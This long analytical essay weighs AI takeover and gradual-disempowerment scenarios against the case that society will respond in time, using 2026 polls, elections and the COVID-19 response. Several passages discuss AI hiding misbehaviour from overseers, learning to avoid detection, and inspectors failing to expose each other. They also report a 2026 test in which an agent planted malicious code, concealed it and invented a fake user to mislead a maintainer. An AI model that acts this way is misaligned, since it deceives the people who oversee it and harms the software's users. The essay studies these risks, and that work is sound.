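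Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, explained how punishment could teach an AI the wrong lesson. Suppose an AI disables a server, somebody notices, and the developers give the behaviour a low score. The AI may learn not to misbehave, or it may learn to misbehave only where nobody will find out. Either lesson would raise its scores, and Christiano thought it unclear which one training would produce. Both lessons discourage misbehaviour that people would catch, so incidents could become rarer either way, and a society that judged its safety by counting them could not tell which lesson its AIs had learned.

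People have an earlier chance to escape, while they still understand enough to shut down the new factories, but they choose not to because no country will stop alone. A reader asked why they couldn't use AI negotiators to broker an international halt. Christiano answered that this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure. Competitive pressure therefore causes much of the harm in a story ostensibly about badly trained machines.

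### Too pessimistic, or not pessimistic enough

Christiano's story differs from the future he expected in that alignment is somewhat harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse. He placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The outcome is worse mainly because people have less time than he expected to work on the problem with help from powerful AI assistants. He guessed that going from a "kind of weird" world to an explosive transformation would take 3 to 30 years, and the story uses the short end of that range. In 2019 he had said that in his median outcome, people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

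The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2019 that partial success at aligning AI would not last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse the damage already done. If they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything. On this view, a long, comfortable decline is unlikely, and early progress on alignment matters a great deal.

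Kokotajlo called the imagined society's competence the story's biggest implausibility, and expected some developers to rely on much cruder methods, such as threatening to unplug an AI that misbehaved. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, asked why AI-written propaganda didn't drive everyone mad first. Christiano replied that the AI systems in the story are good enough to screen out manipulation, because recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Dai objected that a filter might catch a false claim about a product, but would struggle to distinguish an honest conversation about morality from one that an AI had steered towards a chosen conclusion. Christiano conceded that the problem might be too hard for civilization to cope with, though he didn't think it was especially hard in principle.

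Christiano also doubted that society would be this competent, and could imagine AI committing fraud everywhere while people shouted at each other. Although that would be a worse start, the outcome would not necessarily be worse, because fraud on that scale is hard to miss.

The most useful challenge came from a reader who asked why an AI inspector wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the others. Christiano agreed that it would if it could make its case in terms people understood. The scenario works only if the decisive plans still seem acceptable after inspectors have pointed out every problem, which he counted among its more pessimistic assumptions. So a lot depends on whether AI systems can explain one another's plans to people, and researchers can study that before anyone gives AI systems control of a factory.

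### The production web

Version 1a of the scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) begins with several companies selling an AI "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and increasingly trade with one another. They include firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, as well as manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can soon run without anything from firms outside it. Within a few years, most firms in the web have sent their human workers home with generous retirement packages.

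Because human-run banks are too slow, these firms switch to digital currencies, and government auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is very hard to bring a case against the firms under competition law based on harm to consumers. Even the firms' directors can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are certain that the web of firms is working against them, it supplies their basic needs and is too well defended to stop. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, and people die out.

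In version 1c, banks and regulators keep up much better, but the ending is the same. Some banks automate themselves, and more of the firms use them. Regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what the firms spend, how the spending serves their objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. Then some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and those countries' output and exports boom. Stricter countries either loosen their own rules or become less important. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

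The reporting rules in 1c address regulators' ignorance but not the reason firms automated. A national rule slows only the firms it covers. If strict rules held one economy's growth to 8 percent a year while a looser neighbour grew at 10 percent, the neighbour would gain about 20 percent on it in a decade. Rich countries keep expensive labour and environmental laws despite cheaper competitors, so such a gap need not force the stricter country to loosen its rules. The pressure to do so would be much greater if the gap also determined who would win a war.

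Critch calls this kind of pressure a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times without changing the destination. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may even be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

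The production web unfolds in much the same way whether software replaces managers first, as in 1a, or engineers first, as in 1b, because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates the next slow step. Even if regulators shut down one reckless company, or its developer aligned it perfectly, a rival would take its place. Critch therefore wants to make individual systems safe and also to reduce the competitive pressure through more cooperative arrangements between firms and between countries. Competition can also be good, and he supports a proposal for regulators to compete in a kind of market, which would help the rules keep pace with technology.

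Critch's "flash war" scenario illustrates how human oversight can accomplish little when people's orders leave them nothing to decide. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to answer an attack with annihilation. In one version, the system retaliates automatically, and a malfunction kills everyone. In the other, officials make the decision, but they have public instructions to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. It reports one by mistake, and they follow their instructions.

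A reviewer who otherwise admired Critch's production web story pointed out that nearly every version of it assumes firms always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to changes. The selective insurer in Armstrong and Shah's study didn't behave like a firm in Critch's story. Slow adoption would give governments more time, at least until fully automated competitors appeared.

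### Why loyal firms would ruin their owners

Christiano raised a more basic objection by asking Critch how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if each company's AI is aligned with them. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive would warn the board that the whole economy was heading for disaster. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work to secure them because its shareholders need them to survive.

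Critch answered that the board itself would reduce its oversight. At first the AI chief executive meets the directors regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors ask for fewer of them. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from their wishes, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board would like all the others to stop giving up oversight, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may be an obstacle. Critch added that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls multiply. A system that is 99.99 percent reliable at each of a million steps has a chance of about 4 in 10^44 of completing them all without failing.

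That arithmetic holds only if the errors are independent and go uncorrected, and a working feedback loop would correct them. Christiano also said that an AI that keeps the directors happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a textbook case of misalignment. He doubted that the competitive pressure would be so strong, too. In his example, someone who saves 95 percent of their income in a world that saves 99 percent would lose only about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If caring for people costs so little, ruthless firms shouldn't be able to push the others out quickly. Critch replied that small advantages could accumulate without ever being large enough to alarm a regulator.

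Shulman argued that version 1c underrates governments. A handful of powers control most of the world's military strength and a large part of its output, and they have invaded small countries over far smaller threats than human extinction. With honest AI advisers, their leaders would know that unregulated havens could kill them too, and could make considerable sacrifices to close them. Critch still saw at least a 10 percent chance that a race between rival cultures this century would lead them to give up control of their technology until humanity died out. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

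Christiano and Shulman have the stronger argument about extinction, because it is hard to see why loyal machines would let their owners suffocate. But people could become disempowered without going extinct, since most of them own few shares. Directors who have stopped meeting regularly may also be unable to regain control of decisions, even while the dividends keep arriving.

Rohin Shah, who summarised both 2021 stories for an alignment newsletter, thought each relied on people both not knowing how to make AI do what they want and failing to coordinate. He thought neither story would be very plausible if either failure were greatly reduced, and Critch agreed. That is encouraging because society would not need to fix both, but competition weakens coordination and also leaves less time for alignment research.

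### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Christiano's main reason for optimism in 2021 was time, but he no longer expects there to be much. On 9 November 2026 he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in control, and anyone trying to stop them, including the American president, would be as helpless as a private citizen fighting the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

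A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path at perhaps one in three. He also doubted that risk assessment and governance were mature enough for people to notice when things started to go wrong and respond. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen. These are one well-placed expert's judgements about a faster and more violent loss of control than the one in his story.

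Some of the mechanisms are the same, though. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports the expert's argument that an AI resisting a shutdown could confuse the public about who was to blame. People might not know whether they were seeing a dangerous AI, or a government or company abusing one. A government could be right about the danger and still fail to convince the public, much as people in the story can no longer judge the watchdogs.

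Christiano's example of AI gaming its supervisors was real. In a British government safety test earlier in 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude put malicious code on a public software site. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that it then hid what it had done and invented a user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. People found out, so the correction that fails in the story was still possible.

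Christiano also described a trap that resembles version 1c. The United States might conclude that further development was unsafe only after an adversary had obtained the technology, and would then have to carry on regardless or stop while the adversary continued. He proposed pausing improvements to training algorithms now, until the companies can protect them from theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thought the security work might take 6 to 12 months and admitted that few people shared his view. The proposal at least addresses the right problem in Critch's story, because a country can slow down more easily if its rivals can't steal what it has already built.

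### Failures that need little cunning

The 2021 stories depend on AI that outgrows human understanding. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI) posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, argues that a much less capable AI might be enough. Most scenarios are about whether a brilliant AI could defeat a reasonably competent civilization, but the essay considers a moderately superhuman AI and a civilization that responds badly to new technology.

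It lists failures in which the danger is obvious and people proceed anyway. A minister orders a laboratory to switch off its safety filters because they hurt industry. Companies leave out an alignment technique because it raises costs by 2 percent. Officials play down early warnings, including deaths. People openly help an AI with bad goals because they find it exciting or profitable, so it never has to deceive them. *Slopworld 2035: The Dangers of Mediocre AI* extends the idea to AI that is less intelligent than people, with a story in which hype, greed and overconfidence let such AI disempower humanity.

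The essay cites real blunders as evidence of human incompetence. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the reward signal in a training run, and while the team slept, the model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting messages. These cases show carelessness among people who should know better, but not an inability to recover, since people noticed both problems and ended them.

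One reader replied that a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely without superintelligence. AI development needs chip factories, research laboratories and a usable internet, and a civilization that managed everything badly might destroy those first. That would be terrible for many people, but it could stop AI from advancing far enough to take permanent control. Another reader hoped for a near miss that would do enough damage to make organisations careful.

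The low-competence cases would fail at a different point from Christiano's. In his scenario, people would act on a true warning if they could recognise one, so AI that explained itself clearly might save them. But if a government has read the warning and still prefers the 2 percent, voters, courts or other countries would have to change its mind.

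## The argument that society will respond in time

Optimists expect voters, courts and other countries to do exactly that. People have regulated most of the technologies that frightened them, and they would have even more reason to regulate one that threatened to take power out of their hands. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Serious harm from AI becomes visible before it is irreversible.
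2. People's concern rises with the danger.
3. Concerned people can still act.
4. Their action works.

All four have to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of a successful response would be about 41 percent. But society may get more than one try. With three independent tries at 41 percent, the chance that at least one works is about 79 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and real tries wouldn't be independent, because an arms race that caused the first to fail would probably still be going on during the second. Still, optimists care so much about pace because a slow takeoff allows more tries.

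### Who makes the argument

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, complained in November 2023 that stories about AI risk tend to assume hardly anyone will pay attention until it is too late. In one such story, by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, a virus made with the help of AI kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, another researcher, replied that people understand oil spills, whereas deaths caused by a new technology that gets stronger every year would make them worry about what came next. Barnett thought 2023 had proved Schubert right. Leading AI scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, Congress had held a hearing, Britain had hosted a summit and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, all before AI had done much harm.

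Barnett expected rules to get stricter as AI got stronger. He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible rules for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. One possible method was to make many slightly different copies of a model and see whether an honest one exposed the others. He worried more about hasty, badly informed rules than about a lack of rules. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from breaking digital locks even when they infringed nobody's copyright.

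Barnett also said that the values of AI systems might drift over the long term, a problem he did not expect society to solve by default. Of the problems he listed, this is the closest to gradual disempowerment, so his optimism applies more to sudden takeovers than to slow ones. He has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, which gives him a stake in the answer.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, gives a shorter version of this argument in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* (2025). He calls the underlying risk of catastrophe "actually pretty high" but says he is optimistic because, if the risk is high enough, all of humanity will at some point unite to prevent the disaster. He doesn't say when this would happen, and he admits that organising all of humanity is very tough. COVID-19 is an example of people rallying, since governments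 that had done little in January 2020 were closing schools in March.

Even if Pichai is right about how people react, a higher risk could still leave them worse off. Suppose a 10 percent danger prompts a successful response one time in five, and a 50 percent danger prompts one four times in five. The remaining risk is 8 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

The most developed version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt the products. Adoption is slow because people and institutions have to change how they work. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until factory owners reorganised their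 buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

If more advanced AI spreads at a similar pace, governments will have decades to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI through audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Firms would mostly pay for this willingly, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They advise governments to build resilience, the ability to keep functioning after a shock. Much of their advice is uncontroversial, such as protecting the free press, hiring technical experts and requiring companies to report incidents. They also favour making powerful AI widely available, though they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

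The essay describes what its two writers consider the median outcome. It doesn't cover military AI or what comes after the world it describes, in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025. In November 2025 the two published a statement of common ground with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, which predicts a very fast takeoff. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built strong artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. The two camps therefore disagree largely about timing.

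### Harm that people can see

Self-driving cars fit the first premise well. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits about three weeks later. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, its more cautious rival. They expect people to catch other dangerous systems early too. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with an important decision.

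People can also catch less dramatic faults if there is a clear right answer. The medical software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis. Researchers could measure the failure because they could check which patients had sepsis.

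Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. Researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, because teenage unhappiness and bitter elections have many possible causes, and regulators have been slow to act. Gradual disempowerment looks more like this than like a car accident. If councillors stop questioning their software, or readers slowly adopt opinions that AI systems wrote, nobody can point to the moment when the harm happened. Even a warning shot might not help much if people couldn't agree on what had caused it.

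Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to contribute to job losses, concentration of power and democratic backsliding. They call such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these effects could reinforce one another until human disempowerment became permanent, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives little reason to rule that out.

Trying AI out on less important tasks first also fails if the AI behaves well only until the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. Christiano worried that punishing bad behaviour might teach AI only to avoid getting caught. Nobody has shown that the available methods would reliably distinguish good behaviour from hidden bad behaviour in a very capable system.

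The argument also depends on how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that regulators might act too late if adoption were fast enough, but in 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks. There is now at least one important exception, because AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. This weakens the optimists' case, since those companies are building the next generation of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption has been more accurate in other industries, as with the insurer that turned down most of its staff's ideas for using AI.

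### Concern in the polls

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent held this view, including 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought development was too slow.

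Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all of them, even though the wording of a question can change the answers a lot. In the latest survey by the Pew Research Center, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, while 9 percent were more excited.

People can become concerned without a catastrophe, as Barnett said, but it is less clear that their concern rises with the danger. When Pew asked Americans the same question in August 2023, 52 percent were also more concerned than excited. Over the next three years, AI went from chatbots that made elementary mistakes to agents that solve famous mathematical problems, yet that share ended up the same. The Quinnipiac University Poll found little change between March and September 2026 in how many people expected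 AI to do them more harm than good. People may have become more certain or more frightened, but these questions don't measure that.

Fear that AI will end humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61 percent and 44 percent in September 2026. Both groups had seen the same progress in AI, so something besides the danger must explain the difference, and party loyalty is an obvious candidate. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks very serious. If this divergence continues, agreeing on a response could take longer even as more people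 become worried.

There is still a good deal of agreement about what the government should do. In Labow's poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. But people may not all mean the same thing by this. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own, neither of which describes a gradual loss of influence.

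### What worried voters did

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Franzen (2026) says in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that this gives them new power to investigate and legislate. Anger over data centres helped some Democrats win, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Well-funded groups that wanted faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories.

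Voters were even clearer when they voted on data centres directly. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that opponents won 40 of 41 local contests, with voters approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejecting 13 that would have supported them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities also opposed building data centres in their own community.

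Yet AI hardly affected how people chose between candidates. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1 percent chose AI as the reason for their vote, the lowest share for any option. This is compatible with the local results, because people can care most about prices and still vote against a data centre. But it suggests that members of Congress will lose few votes by doing nothing about AI. Voters might also doubt that switching parties would help, since 39 percent in Labow's poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

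Voters can oppose a data centre for reasons other than disempowerment. Mills describes complaints about electricity bills and water, and Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless". Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, heard from voters whose concerns were closer to disempowerment. They were angry because the world seemed to be speeding up and slipping out of their control. But when a moderator asked how politicians could respond to workers' fears, Mamo said that nobody had a robust set of policies yet.

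Local bans show that concerned people could still act in 2026, and that the industry's money didn't stop them. The bans' effect on AI is less certain, because a company that loses a vote in one county can build in another. If enough counties refuse, computing power will become more expensive and AI may develop more slowly, which would leave more time for other measures. Congress could do more, but its new members don't take their seats until January 2027, and the president can veto its bills.

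### An early response that did not last

Barnett's main evidence was Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required companies to tell the government when they were training the most powerful models and to share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The United States had responded early, as Barnett said, but its federal government then loosened the rules while AI was getting much stronger.

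Barnett could fairly reply that his forecast runs until 2035 and that the European Union and several American states have since passed laws. Some institutions from that period have also lasted. Britain's AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2023 and since slightly renamed, ran the 2026 test in which an Anthropic agent planted malicious code. An executive order is also unusually easy to cancel. But gradual disempowerment could take decades, and a rule that a new government can cancel after one election offers little protection over that time.

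Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods, are less reassured by government involvement alone. In *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a supplement to their 2025 book, they say that depends on how and how soon governments act. In Washington they often met policymakers who thought the companies had AI under control, while people in the industry told them that regulation would fix the problem. Their most egregious example is Pichai, who runs one of the companies creating the risk and expects humanity to rally against it. Many people can be concerned and still do nothing if they are all waiting for somebody else to act.

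As of August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares saw no serious response from any government. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that a year later, some company leaders were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but Trump resisted because China might gain an advantage. More concern among Americans would not remove that competitive pressure, since they don't choose China's government, but they could elect a president who was more willing to negotiate.

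There is also serious disagreement about what governments should do. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, which would require tight control over the chips and companies involved. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting who can build powerful AI is infeasible and would concentrate it in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it. Both sides could support some measures, such as incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. But their main strategies conflict, so a government could act early and with strong public support, and still make matters worse by choosing the wrong one.

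### Help from AI

A society with powerful AI can use it to help respond. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this by having AI agents do alignment research. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, excessive flattery and giving in to users' attempts to bypass safeguards. They had to keep the models about as capable as before.

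The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used for training, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat ideas from experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

This is good evidence that AI can speed up some safety research. Every failure already had a public benchmark, which helped the agents see whether they were making progress. A model could still learn to do well on the benchmark without becoming more honest, though the extra tests make this less likely for the failures in the study. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for whether citizens are losing influence over their government, and more AI researchers won't help much until someone decides what to measure.

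Faster research also shortens only part of the response lag. Suppose it takes a year to notice a danger, two years to agree to act, one to design a measure and one to enforce it. If AI cuts the design time to a month, the total falls from five years to just over four. Faster research would have made almost no difference to Robodebt, which the government already knew how to stop. AI could also help with the other parts, for example by finding harm sooner or checking whether companies are obeying a rule, but officials would have to want the help.

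They would also need to know which of its suggestions to trust. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. The models did poorly, as did models tested in November. An official who couldn't assess a safety plan would therefore gain little by asking a model to do it.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness in the proposals that models write themselves. It compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote using research available in 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals covered similar problems and methods but rarely included the concrete approaches that people went on to pursue. In a blind review, experts thought the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in their chances of success. Funders who relied on a quick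 reading could therefore back many well-written projects that were unlikely to work.

If companies use AI researchers mostly to make AI more powerful rather than safer, AI could bring the point of no return forward by more than it shortens the response lag.

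## What COVID-19 shows about collective response

In early 2020, almost every government faced the same new danger. Researchers can count the deaths and compare what different countries did, which nobody can yet do for AI. COVID-19 is therefore a partial test of Pichai's hope that humanity will unite against a threat once it is serious enough.

### The lost month

Health officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019. Three days later, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about it. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and on 20 January the government confirmed that the virus was spreading from person to person. China had already sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January.

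Many other governments did little for several more weeks. UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* reports that an independent panel, which reviewed the response at the request of the WHO's members, called February 2020 "a lost month". The panel also thought the emergency declaration took too long.

Some of the warnings were much older. SARS, caused by a related virus, reached 29 countries and territories in 2003 and killed 774 people. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021) explains that health workers could contain SARS by isolating the sick, because patients did not infect others until several days after their symptoms began. Experts knew that a virus that could spread earlier in the illness would be far more dangerous, and for years they urged governments to prepare for a pandemic.

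Heather Hallett, the chair of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, summed up the response as "too little, too late" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. All four UK governments knew that in a reasonable worst case, up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus. But officials had assured ministers that the country was well prepared, and there was too little testing to show how far the virus had spread. By 13 March, it was clear that there were several times as many cases as the government had estimated, according to the inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Ministers advised people to avoid contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March.

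That order came 53 days after the WHO's declaration. Governments had noticed the danger early, though they couldn't see how close it was. They spent most of the delay agreeing to act. Nobody had designed a lockdown in advance or worked out how to end one, so ministers improvised. Most people obeyed the first lockdown, but Hallett found that the regulations were often too complicated and very hard to enforce.

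Infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days by mid-March, so waiting a week roughly quadrupled them. The inquiry cites modelling which suggests that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. That is about a tenth of the more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19 that the UK recorded by the end of 2023, according to The Week's *UK's COVID lockdown delay led to 23 000 excess deaths inquiry concludes* (2025). The true figure could be quite different, because the estimate depends on a model and people had begun to keep apart before the lockdown order. Hallett also thinks that earlier, milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

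### Countries that had practised

In October 2019, researchers at Johns Hopkins University, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how ready they were for an epidemic. The United States ranked first, the United Kingdom second, South Korea ninth and New Zealand 35th. By the end of 2021, the top two countries had each reported more than 2,000 COVID-19 deaths per million people, compared with about 110 in South Korea and 10 in New Zealand.

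Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the index, found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality after adjusting for age and for underreporting of deaths. The adjustments matter because countries with good health systems find and report more of their deaths and tend to have older populations. But even with adjustments, the United States, which the index had ranked first, did not have the best response. The index was better at measuring laboratories and written plans than at predicting whether leaders would use them. The Independent Panel thought that leadership and competence had counted for more than money. Its study of 28 countries, quoted in Daily Maverick (2021), found that the ones that kept falling behind the virus had "devalued science, failed to build trust" and followed inconsistent strategies.

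South Korea had a smaller disaster to learn from. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and trace infected people's contacts. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four confirmed cases, health officials called a meeting with test makers, and the officials approved the first test about a week later. Britain had so few tests that on 12 March it stopped trying to test everyone with symptoms outside hospital.

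Taiwan, where SARS had killed dozens of people, began checking passengers from Wuhan on the day the city reported its first cases. It recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020, in a population of more than 23 million. Being islands helped Taiwan and New Zealand, but Britain is also an island and had a far higher death rate.

The panel also concluded that the pandemic was preventable, because several countries that acted straight after the WHO's declaration had few deaths, according to Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021). This is strong evidence that other countries could have saved many lives, but weaker evidence that anyone could have stopped the virus worldwide, which is much harder than a handful of governments protecting their own people.

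Experience with past epidemics also prepared societies for some parts of the response better than others. Hong Kong remembered SARS well and kept COVID-19 out for most of two years, but it vaccinated too few of its oldest residents. When the Omicron variant arrived in early 2022, about 9,000 people died within a few months.

### The vaccines

Moderna finalised its vaccine's design by 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genome was published. A volunteer received the first dose on 16 March, a week before Britain locked down. Trials took most of the rest of the year. Britain approved the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the genome's publication. Russia and China had authorised vaccines earlier without waiting for the results of large trials. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps.

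The WHO estimates that there were 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, with a plausible range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Countries reported only 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths in those years. Vaccines prevented many deaths, but researchers disagree widely about how many. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year, or 14.4 million if they counted only reported COVID-19 deaths. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated that it prevented about 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million.

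The two estimates rest on different assumptions about how deadly an infection was and how many people would have caught the virus without a vaccine. By either estimate, vaccination was one of the great successes of the pandemic. But years later, even with death records from most of the world, experts disagreed by more than a factor of five about how well the most important measure had worked. Measuring whether an AI policy had preserved people's influence would be much harder.

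Vaccines also reached people very unevenly. According to the Independent Panel, in spring 2021 rich countries had secured enough doses to cover their populations more than twice over, while fewer than 1 percent of people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

### The second and third attempts

A feedback loop should make the second response better than the first, but Britain's response did not improve until the third or fourth attempt. Scientists had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic, and by the autumn of 2020 Britain had far more tests and much better data. Yet England tried weak local restrictions before locking down again on 5 November. Welsh ministers received advice on 5 October to tighten restrictions but did not do so until the 23rd. Hallett calls the repetition of the earlier failings "inexcusable".

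Scotland acted faster that autumn with strict local measures, and avoided a national lockdown until the more contagious Alpha variant spread at the end of the year. All four governments kept planning to relax the rules for Christmas while cases rose, and had to impose another lockdown in January.

They did better in 2021. When the Delta variant appeared, they delayed lifting restrictions so that more people could get vaccinated. But they still had no detailed plan for a variant that could evade the vaccines, even though advisers had repeatedly named this as the biggest strategic risk. Omicron arrived that winter, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry counted over 30,000 British deaths with the virus from November to the following June. It says the result would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

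### Rules, feedback loops and guarantees

Rules such as lockdowns, border closures and limits on gatherings worked, but they did enormous harm, and they worked best where officials knew when and where to apply them. Officials learned this from feedback loops such as testing and contact tracing. South Korea avoided a national lockdown in 2020 largely because it could find infected people quickly. In Britain, the scientific advice was good but ministers often acted on it late, so more data alone would not have ensured a timely response.

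The vaccines came with something close to a security guarantee. Before regulators approved its vaccine, Pfizer gave about 43,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo. Of those who fell ill with COVID-19 at least a week after their second dose, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. Regulators therefore had good evidence in advance that the vaccine reduced a specific harm. The guarantee had limits, since the vaccines were much less effective at preventing infection with Omicron, but they still protected most people from severe illness.

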